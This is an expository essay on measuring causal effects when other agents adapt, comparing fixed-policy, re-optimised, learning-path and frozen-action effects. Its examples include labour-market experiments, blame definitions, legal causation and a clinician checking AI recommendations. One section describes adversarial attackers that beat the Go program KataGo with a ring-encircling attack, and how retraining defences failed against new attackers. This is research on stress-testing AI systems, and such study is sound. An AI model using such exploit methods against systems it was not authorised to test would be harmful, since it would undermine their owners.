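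They simulated the subsidy in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s, in which people differ in ability, choose how much education to get, and earn wages that depend on how many others have the same skills. A proportional tax pays for the subsidy.

| | Wages fixed | Wages adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Change in college attendance with a $500 subsidy | +5.3% | +0.46% |
| Share of people who switch to college with a $5,000 subsidy | 23.6% | 2.5% |

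If the model is right, the estimate with fixed wages is more than ten times too large for the $500 subsidy. Each student in the estimate chooses the best response to the lower fee, so it is not a pure fixed-policy effect. But it leaves out how all the other students' choices affect that student's future wage.

How soon the difference appears depends on what people expect. If students foresee the fall in graduates' wages, attendance barely rises even in the short run. If they expect current wages to last, the short-run increase is much closer to the estimate with fixed wages.

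The simulation also shows why finding a comparison group can be hard. In it, 44% of people go to college with or without the $5,000 subsidy. They lose about $18,200 in lifetime earnings through lower wages and higher taxes, and the subsidy slightly more than makes up for this. Another 53% don't go in either case. Their skills become scarcer, which raises their lifetime earnings by about $9,500, but higher taxes cancel out the gain. The subsidy affects the wages of both groups even though neither changes its choice, so an analyst could not use either group's wages to show what would have happened without it. A further 0.3% of people go to college only if there is no subsidy.

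Both columns of the table come from the same simulated economy. To observe the difference between them in a real economy, researchers would have to vary how many people a policy reaches.

### Jobseekers who compete for the same jobs

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) did this in an experiment in France. Their paper, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. The government paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. Participants were each supposed to meet their caseworker every week. The researchers wanted to know whether participants found jobs that would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers.

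The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered counselling, which was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Within each market, they then selected that share of jobseekers at random. About 35% of those offered counselling took it up. The main results cover whether the 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start had a long-term job after eight months.

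| Comparison | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| People with an offer and people without one in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| People without an offer in areas with the programme and people in areas without it | −2.1 points |
| People with an offer and people in areas without the programme | About +0.4 points |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the result in the first row. Most of the apparent gain in that row comes from the comparison group's losses, and the difference in the third row is too small to distinguish from zero.

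Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who actually received counselling. For every 1,000 of them, 36 more had found long-term jobs than if there had been no programme. But there were 2,300 eligible people without counselling in the same areas for every 1,000 participants, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them means 48 fewer jobs. The researchers warn against taking the resulting net loss of 12 jobs too seriously, since the true figure could be zero, but they could not rule out that the programme had no net benefit. A within-area comparison would have shown a gain of 57 jobs.

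The evidence for displacement is weaker than it may look from these figures. The −2.1 estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the displacement appears among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They also could not confirm that displacement rises with the share of people who get an offer. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so even raising the share of graduates with an offer from 25% to 75% changed the share among all young jobseekers by less than 10 points. But displacement was largest where their theory predicted it would be, in areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began. It reached 7.7 points there and was roughly zero elsewhere.

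Displacement does not show that anybody adopted a new policy. In the researchers' model, jobseekers without counselling search exactly as hard as before, but they find fewer jobs because others reach the vacancies first and firms do not create enough new ones. An analysis could therefore have held jobseekers' policies fixed and still found the displacement, but it would have missed it by looking only at the outcomes of people who were offered counselling.

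### Direct and market-mediated effects

The French design needs many separate labour markets. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, showed how to measure both kinds of effect within one large market. They consider a small increase in the share of people who receive a treatment, and divide its effect on the average outcome into two parts:

- total effect = average direct effect + average indirect effect

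The direct effect is the effect of one person's treatment on that person's own outcome, and the indirect effect is its total effect on everyone else's outcomes. In a large market, the effect on each other person is tiny, but the total may be large because there are so many people.

To calculate the indirect effect, they assume that people affect each other only through prices. A treatment that makes people want more of a good raises its price until demand equals supply again, and the higher price affects everybody. For a market with one good:

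- indirect effect = −(effect of the price on the average outcome) × (direct effect of the treatment on excess demand) / (effect of the price on excess demand)

Excess demand is demand minus supply. The last two factors give the price change that makes them equal again, and the first converts that into a change in outcomes.

A small change to the workshop example shows this. Suppose B inspects parts from a thousand workers but has time for only 26% of the parts. If every worker is careful, B has just enough time to inspect every marked part. If some work fast, more parts are marked than B has time to inspect, so B chooses among them at random. The chance that B inspects a marked part then plays the role of the price, because it changes until the inspections fit into B's time.

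When one worker switches to fast, each of that worker's parts is 0.08 more likely to ship defective, as before, which is the direct effect. Each of those parts also needs 0.24 more inspections on average, which B takes from other marked parts. Among careful workers' parts, 26% are marked and 8% are both marked and defective, so each lost inspection lets through 0.08/0.26 defects on average. The indirect effect is therefore 0.24 × 0.08/0.26 = 0.074, and the total is 0.154. Nearly half of the additional defects are in other workers' parts, and an analyst who checked only the fast worker's parts would miss them.

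An ordinary experiment that randomises individuals within the market can estimate the direct effect. Munro, Wager and Xu also add small random price changes for individual participants to learn how prices affect outcomes and demand. The method fails if people also influence each other in ways that prices do not capture, or if one participant is large enough to move the market alone.

It also describes a small change, and a large change can have a different effect per person. If all thousand workers switched, B could inspect only 52% of marked parts, and the share of all parts that ship defective would rise from 2% to 29.2%. That effect, 0.272, is well above 0.154. An experiment that made half the workers fast and compared their parts with the others' would find a difference of 0.181, which also underestimates the effect of all the workers switching.

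### Predicting late behaviour from early behaviour

Companies and governments often have to decide before people have finished adapting. Toulis and Parkes (2015) developed a method for this situation in *Long-term Causal Effects of Interventions in Multiagent Economic Mechanisms*. In a typical case, an auction house tries two formats, with half the bidders in each, and wants to know what revenue would be much later if every bidder used one format or the other. The analyst therefore has to extrapolate from half the bidders to all of them and from the first weeks to a later date.

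The method combines two models. The behavioural model assumes that each agent follows one of a few types of behaviour at any time, and gives the probabilities of that type's actions. Toulis and Parkes use three types:

- agents who choose at random;
- agents who tend to choose what pays best against the first type;
- agents who tend to choose what pays best given what they believe about the less sophisticated types.

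The second model describes how the shares of these types change. After a transformation that keeps each share between 0 and 1, each period's shares depend on a constant, the previous period's shares and random noise.

The analyst fits both models to the early data, projects the shares forward to the later date, and converts them back into actions and revenue. The difference in revenue between the two formats is the long-term effect. This is a learning-path effect. Simulating the learning paths in the earlier section requires knowing the agents' learning rule, but here the analyst estimates the path from data instead.

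Three assumptions make the extrapolation possible. Agents must start with the same mix of behaviours whichever format they enter. Given the format and the past mix of behaviours, it must not matter how the experimenter divided up the agents. And the model of how the mix changes must be right.

Toulis and Parkes tested the method on data from an older laboratory experiment with 40 people. Half played a game in which one side received $10 for a win and paid $6 for a loss. For the other half, the amounts were $15 and $1. They fitted their models to the first three of four periods and predicted the fourth, which stood for the long term. For the outcome, they imagined that the organiser charged a fee for each action, and repeated the calculation with 25 random sets of fees.

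| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Toulis and Parkes | 0.045 |
| Comparing the two games in one early period | 0.185 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.361 |

Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. It was at a disadvantage because it normally needs data from before the intervention, and the experiment had none.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the "long term" was only one period after the last data used, and the frequencies of most actions had not changed much by then. The test also covered only the extrapolation over time. The true values came from 20 people in each game, so nobody observed what would happen if all 40 played the same one.

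Early data may also contain no sign of a later change. In the learning example from the workshop, B inspected only marked parts for 15 batches, then suddenly began inspecting everything. A model fitted to the inspections in the first 10 batches would predict no change. To predict the switch, the analyst would need to know that B was revising an estimate of the defect rate.

### A Go program before and after retraining

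AI systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure an effect against a fixed program and measure it again after its developers have responded. The board game Go provides a well-documented case.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays Go better than any human. They kept KataGo's network fixed, and the attackers could use it to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well in general. In the most effective attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not defend it until it is too late. Human experts learned to win the same way.

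The 97% was measured against a fixed policy. KataGo responded to every move, but its policy could not change between games. Its developers later added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this retrained version and two other defences. One alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them, and the other used a different type of neural network.

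Some of the defences worked against known attacks, so the original 97% win rate would have poorly predicted how the old attackers would do against an updated program. But none of the defences withstood newly trained attackers. These won 91% of games against the version KataGo's developers had retrained, mostly with variations on the same ring attack.

A developer who tested the retrained program only against the old attackers would have made the original mistake in reverse, by holding the attacker's policy fixed. The attackers' influence looks large, then small, then large again, depending on which side adapted last. Each result is correct for the pair of policies the researchers tested.

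### Checks on whether co-players adapted

The most direct check compares what co-players do in response to the same observations before and after the change. The overall inspection rate rises when A switches to fast even if B's policy stays the same, so the rise is not evidence of adaptation. The analyst should look separately at marked and unmarked parts. If B starts to inspect unmarked parts, which it never did before, its policy has changed.

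This check can be far more sensitive than counting defects. In the example with fines, a higher fine led B to inspect 1/6 of unmarked parts instead of 3/8. With 100 unmarked parts from each period, out of about 180 parts per period, that drop would be more than three standard errors. The analyst would need over 4,000 parts from each period to detect the resulting rise in shipped defects as clearly.

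The same data can show how much of a wrong prediction was due to adaptation. Suppose the fixed-policy prediction was 10%, but only 4% of parts ship defective after A's switch, and B now inspects 3/8 of unmarked parts. The analyst puts B's new inspection rates into the old model:

- predicted with B's old policy: 10%
- predicted with B's new policy: 0.50 × 0.20 × 5/8 = 6.25%
- observed: 4%

The prediction missed by 6 points, and B's new policy accounts for 3.75 of them. The other 2.25 must have another cause, such as A spoiling fewer parts than expected.

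The check can mislead if co-players observe something the analyst does not record. If B has always inspected more when the workshop sounds hurried, its response to unmarked parts will appear to change when A speeds up, even though its policy is the same. A real change could also have another cause, such as a stricter inspector replacing B that week. If the rates have not changed, B may not have reacted yet.

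Comparing early and late effects helps detect slow reactions, such as B's in the learning example, where the effect changed sign once B reacted. The analyst also needs a similar workshop without the change, since the rate of shipped defects might have moved anyway. Even then, a fading effect may not mean that co-players adapted. In the French experiment, the differences between the groups had disappeared after 12 months, but the agencies were paid for placing people within six months, so the direct benefit would probably have faded anyway. The comparison can also miss adaptation. Co-players who know about a change in advance may adapt before it happens, as do the students in the tuition model who foresee lower wages, and the early and late effects will then be the same.

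An analyst who can run an experiment should consider randomising whole groups, such as workshops or towns, so that each group's outcome includes its members' responses to each other. The analyst could also vary the share treated, as Crépon and colleagues did, and tell co-players about the change in only some of the groups. The difference between informed and uninformed groups measures the effect of knowing. This design requires many groups that have little contact with each other, and even the 235 labour markets in Crépon and colleagues' study were too few to show whether displacement rises with the share treated. It also misses any response on a larger scale than the group. Subsidising tuition in a few towns would hardly change graduates' wages across the country, so an experiment there could come close to the 5.3% in Heckman and colleagues' simulation and still be a poor guide to the effect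 of a national subsidy. The outcomes alone also do not show whether people changed their policies or, like the French jobseekers without counselling, followed the same ones with less success.

If no experiment is possible, the analyst can let the co-players adapt in a simulation and see how much the estimate changes. Economists began to do this soon after Lucas's paper. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* simulated different rates of money growth in two existing models of the US economy, with people's expectations responding to each policy. With artificial agents, the analyst can retrain copies of the actual co-players. The analyst should then retrain the agent under study too, because the Go defences looked effective only until somebody trained a new attacker.

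A simulation shows what co-players would do if the analyst has the right payoffs and learning rule, but it cannot confirm that real co-players will do the same. If the simulated co-players do not adapt, they may have had no reason to, or the analyst may have stopped training too early. When a game has several equilibria and the model predicts a set of outcomes, an observed outcome outside the set is evidence against the model, but one inside a wide set supports it only weakly.

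## Choosing the assumption that fits the purpose

Checks on B's inspections can show whether B adapted to A's faster work, but which effect the workshop's owner should report depends on what the owner wants to know. An owner who asks why one defective part reached a customer needs a different imagined case from an owner who is deciding whether to raise the fine.

Sometimes the two assumptions give the same result. In the prisoner's dilemma that Mishra and colleagues use, both prisoners would still defect if the sentence for mutual defection rose from two years to three, because a prisoner who cooperates alone serves five. Their combined sentence would rise from four years to six whether or not they knew about the change. An analyst can therefore start by checking whether a change gives any co-player a reason to act differently.

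### The case for fixed policies

A fixed-policy effect is based on the policies the agents actually followed. B inspected only marked parts, and the analyst can confirm this from the records without knowing B's payoffs or having a theory of how B chooses. A fixed-policy effect suits explanations of a single episode, such as one hurried part, because a single episode gives B no reason to revise its policy.

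A fixed-policy effect can still be useful even though it may not stay accurate, since people keep a policy only as long as it suits them (the Lucas critique). When B learned from batches, the fixed-policy effect was exactly right for the first 15.

A more serious problem can arise even in a single episode. The imagined case may put a co-player in a situation it has never faced, like the hiring system that had never seen a graduate. The analyst then can't work out what it would do from the records or by assuming best responses. An artificial agent can be tested in the new situation, but for people it is safer to report a range.

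### The case for re-optimisation

People respond to lasting changes they know about. An analyst who ignores this may get even the sign of the effect wrong, as in the examples of the higher fine in the workshop and the leader's public commitment.

One objection to re-optimisation is that it replaces the real agents with ideal ones. The real B may be slow, misinformed or satisfied with a good-enough policy.

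This objection has a good reply when the purpose is forecasting. Assuming that B never responds is just as unrealistic as assuming that it responds optimally, and the analyst can allow for nearly optimal policies and report the resulting range. The reply doesn't work for assigning blame, because shares based on best responses may not depend on what the agents actually did, as the calculation of credit and blame showed.

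The learning-path effect avoids both extremes, but only if the analyst knows the learning rule, which past records may not reveal.

### The case for frozen actions

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy would have thrown another rock if she had not. With Billy's policy fixed, Suzy's throw made no difference, because the bottle would have shattered anyway, yet she clearly broke it.

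The definition of causation they adopt gets this right by holding Billy's action fixed. An event counts as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, with some other variables held at their actual values. Billy did not throw, so if we imagine that Suzy did not throw and keep Billy's action the same, the bottle survives. Suzy's throw therefore caused it to shatter.

The objection is that this imagined Billy contradicts what we know about him. B ignoring a mark in plain view is equally strange. Why should we learn anything from behaviour that nobody would show?

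Freezing actions is the assumption that most clearly separates what Suzy's throw did from what Billy was ready to do. But the resulting effect is not a forecast, and an owner who used it as one would greatly overestimate the damage from A's switch, even if B kept its policy. The analyst also has to say whose actions are frozen, since the definition allows some variables to stay fixed while others respond.

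### Players who expect others to notice

The test for a Nash equilibrium also holds the other agents' policies fixed while changing one agent's policy. Halpern and Pass (2013) question this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. They call players translucent if a change in one player's plans may be visible to the others before they act.

In their example, each of two firms can cooperate with the other or sue it. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Whatever the other firm does, suing pays r more than cooperating, so both firms sue in the only Nash equilibrium. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate, but believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. Its expected payoffs are:

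- cooperate: 0
- sue: r − pε

If pε is greater than r, the firm does better by cooperating.

The same reasoning applies to the workshop with a fine of 1. If B inspects only marked parts, careful work costs A 0.43 per part in effort and fines. Fast work costs 0.40 if B does not notice and 0.50 if B notices and inspects everything. A should therefore stay careful if the chance of B noticing is above 30%. If A does, 2% of parts ship defective, compared with 5.2% in the mixed equilibrium. At a fine of 1.05, the threshold falls to 13%. If A puts the chance at 20%, raising the fine from 1 to 1.05 makes careful work worthwhile, so it could improve quality instead of reducing it.

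B's threat is credible here because full inspection is B's best response to fast work. Halpern and Pass require this in their main result. They assume that every player is rational, believes that the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, believes that the others believe the same, and so on. They then compare two cases:

- If a switch leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the result is the same as in standard game theory.
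- If the others may respond in any rational way, a strategy is ruled out only when the worst payoff from some alternative is better than its own best payoff. The test is repeated with the strategies that remain.

Cooperation between the firms passes the second test. Its best payoff is 0, and the worst payoff from suing is r − p, which is negative.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where selfish players would not. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b. Let β be the probability that the other player intends to cooperate, and α the probability that the other player would detect a plan to defect and defect in response. Then:

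- expected payoff from cooperating = βb − c
- expected payoff from defecting = (1 − α)βb

Cooperating is better if αβb is greater than c. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.8, α has to be above about 42%.

Most of these experiments are anonymous and run on computers, so nobody can detect anything. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that the belief is arguably inappropriate there, and suggest that people bring it with them from everyday life. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. This evidence makes the explanation plausible but does not show that such beliefs cause the cooperation.

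An analyst should keep A's beliefs about B's response separate from the response itself. A's beliefs help explain why A stays careful, but the effect of A's switch depends on whether B would notice it. The analyst can also restore the fixed-policy assumption by treating the leak as something B observes. B's policy is then to inspect everything on hearing that A is fast, and that policy stays the same when A switches. Halpern and Pass considered modelling leaks explicitly but found it cumbersome, because each player's reaction could also leak and prompt another. Explicit modelling is manageable when only one leak is possible.

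*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reaches a compatible result for programs that may be able to read each other's code before acting. This transparency changes what is rational only if it reveals something about how the programs behave. Otherwise, the ordinary test applies, with the opponent's response held fixed. The analyst therefore needs to find out what co-players can observe before they act.

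### The excuse that somebody else would have done it

Suppose A knew that fast work was wrong, but also knew that if any worker refused to do it, the owner would hire another who would. Since 10% of parts would have shipped defective either way, A's choice had a fixed-policy effect of zero. Does the zero effect excuse A?

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that if I don't do something, somebody else will. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover pointed out that a hired assassin could say the same. He still took consequences seriously, and argued that people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

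Derek Parfit argued instead, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This works well for the two workers whose flaws were each enough to ruin a part. It applies less clearly to A, because the replacement never made any parts. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that each person is specially responsible for what he or she does, as opposed to what others do. That fits the frozen-action effect, in which the owner does not hire the replacement and A's fast work adds 8 percentage points to the defect rate.

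The problem also affects formal definitions of blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish and therefore does so too, and the fish die out. No fisherman could have expected to make a difference, so a definition based on individual effects assigns almost no blame to anyone.

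Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask what the group could have done together and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group is highly blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have imposed a fine on overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if they had no common language. This differs from asking what the others would do under fixed or re-optimised policies, because it depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated, not on whether they would have wanted to. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

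In the main example, a bill needs yes votes from at least four of seven committee members to pass, and it fails. Members can put social pressure on each other to vote yes, at a cost. The table shows how a member's degree of blame depends on her vote and on what she believed.

| Her vote | Cost of voting yes | Chance of each other member voting yes without pressure | Group's blame | Her blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
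| No | 2,000 | 60% | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| No | 500 | 60% | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| No | 2,000 | 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Yes | 2,000 | 60% | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Expecting little of the others excused the individual fishermen, but here it increases her blame. If the others are less likely to vote yes, pressure from the whole committee does more good, so failing to apply it is worse. Her blame would fall again if the others were so unlikely to vote yes that pressure could hardly help.

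In the last row, she gets some blame even though she voted for the bill, because she could also have put pressure on the others. This may seem unfair. Similarly, if A and the only available replacement in the workshop could have agreed, at no cost, to refuse fast work, their joint blame is 0.08. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.04, although the replacement did nothing. The method counters the excuse, but only by blaming people for failing to organise.

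### What the agent could foresee

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base an individual's blame on beliefs before the act. Let δ be how much more likely the bad outcome seemed with the action taken than with some alternative. Let k be the additional cost of that alternative, or zero if it was no more expensive. N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much costs matter. Then:

- degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − k) / N

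The analyst calculates this for every alternative and uses the highest result.

In the workshop, careful work costs A an additional 0.35 per part. If N is 1, A's blame for the risk of shipping a defective part depends on what A expects B to do:

| What A expects B to inspect | δ | A's degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Marked parts | 0.08 | 0.052 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

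An agent could exploit this by believing whatever is convenient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst use the beliefs the agent should have had. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warning about patients with heart conditions, and a patient with a heart condition dies. They judge the doctor by the probabilities in the unread warning. Likewise, if A assumed that B inspected everything despite a notice on the wall to the contrary, A's degree of blame is 0.052, not 0.

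The same rule can determine which of B's responses count. If A should have realised that B would not hear about the switch, the relevant effect is the one measured with B's policy held fixed. If A had good reason to think that the owner would tell B, A could expect B to inspect everything, and A deserves less blame even if the message never arrived.

Under the stricter condition in Naumov's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), an agent is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. If this means knowing a method that was certain to work, the condition gives odd results in the workshop. B knew that inspecting a part would catch any defect, so B is to blame for every defective part that ships. A is never to blame, because even careful work sometimes produces defects. The degrees of blame that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use seem more reasonable. If B passes an unmarked part believing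 that A is careful, B's degree is about 0.02, because the risk was small and an inspection would have cost something.

These definitions measure only one part of responsibility. If Suzy knew that Billy was ready to throw, her degree of blameworthiness for the broken bottle is zero, even though she caused it to break. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a judgement of moral responsibility also needs causation and intention.

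### Intervening acts in law

Courts face the same question when one person's act leads to harm through another person's choice. Under the doctrine of intervening acts, a later act can break the chain of causation between a defendant and the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that another person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the chain.

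Two English cases show when courts hold a defendant responsible for a death that another person's act directly caused. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant gave a syringe of heroin to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because the man had freely chosen to inject himself. In *R v Pagett* (1983), the defendant used a girl as a shield while shooting at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction because the officers had acted reasonably in self-defence.

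Neither the frozen-action nor the fixed-policy effect can reproduce both decisions, because neither defendant's act caused the death if the other people's actions are frozen, and both acts did if those people's policies are fixed. The law instead counts some kinds of response and not others, depending on how free the other person was.

Foreseeability also matters. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped from careless guards and damaged a yacht. They acted deliberately, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because this was the sort of harm an escape was likely to cause. An analyst who wants to follow the law therefore has to decide separately for each co-player whether its response counts.

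Legal liability also need not match anyone's share of the blame. As Friedenberg and Halpern note, a court may hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the full damage, so that the victim can collect from whichever can pay.

### A decision table

The table matches common purposes to effects. The second effect shows how much the result depends on the choice of assumption.

| Purpose | Who learns of the change | How long it lasts | Effect to report | Second effect to report beside it |
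|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one episode | Nobody in advance, though co-players may see its results | One action | Fixed-policy effect | Agent-specific effect |
| Assigning blame | Those the agent should have expected to find out | As long as the conduct did | Fixed-policy effect, given what the agent should have believed | Frozen-action effect, with any replacement kept out |
| Crediting agents in training | Co-players, through later updates | One action in each of many games | Frozen-action effect at the current step | Learning-path effect |
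| Replacing an agent | Those who work with it, gradually | Until the next replacement | Learning-path effect | Re-optimised effect |
| Changing a rule | Everyone the rule applies to | Until somebody repeals it | Re-optimised effect in every plausible equilibrium | Learning-path effect over the first months or years |

The first column may need a separate entry for each agent. Mishra and colleagues mention a worker with another job offer that the firm does not know about, and a firm with new hiring quotas that the worker does not know about. Each can respond only to the change it knows about.

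For blame, the fixed-policy effect is only the default. If the agent should have expected co-players to find out and change their policies, the analyst should include that response. The second effect keeps the agent from escaping all blame just because somebody else was ready to do the same thing.

During training, the frozen-action effect leaves out any influence the agent has on what the others learn, so a developer who cares about manipulation or cooperation also needs to measure the learning-path effect.

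Replacing an agent differs from changing a rule because the other agents have to learn the new agent's policy from experience. If someone announces the policy and the other agents believe the announcement, the last row is the better guide.

### A single override and a permanent change

In the failed sepsis treatment described earlier, the override at step 10 applies to one episode and doesn't change the AI's policy, so the fixed-policy effect of 0.82 is the one to report, alongside the agent-specific effect of about 0.37. If the AI's policy were re-optimised, the result would describe a better AI rather than the effect of this override.

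The answer changes if the hospital uses overrides to retrain the AI, because one override could then affect other patients. The analyst would need a learning-path effect to include those patients.

Now suppose the hospital permanently replaces the AI's recommendation policy with a better one. The old policy recommended the wrong treatment for 20% of patients, and the new one does so for 10%. A clinician can check a recommendation, and checking catches three quarters of errors. The clinician counts a wrong treatment as a loss of 1 and a check as a loss of 0.10.

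With the old policy, a check prevented an average loss of 0.15, so the clinician checked every recommendation. With the new policy, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.075, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

| | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations checked | Patients given the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 20% | All | 5% |
| New policy, clinician's policy fixed | 10% | All | 2.5% |
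| New policy, clinician re-optimises | 10% | None | 10% |

The fixed-policy effect is −2.5 percentage points and the re-optimised effect is +5 points. Although the AI makes half as many errors, twice as many patients get the wrong treatment once the clinician re-optimises. The clinician still counts this as an improvement, because the total loss falls from 0.15 to 0.10 per patient. A hospital that cares more about wrong treatments might disagree, and could require clinicians to keep checking.

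The learning-path effect shows when the harm would appear. Suppose the clinician learns the AI's true error rate at the end of each month and moves their own estimate 10% of the way towards it, as B did with defects. In that case, the clinician keeps checking for 11 months. With 1,000 patients a month, 25 fewer patients get the wrong treatment in each of those months, and 50 more get it in each month after that. The cumulative effect becomes harmful in month 17.

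A one-year trial would therefore show 225 fewer wrong treatments and make the new policy look like a success. If the hospital instead announced the new error rate on the first day and the clinician believed it, the clinician would stop checking at once and there would be no early gain.
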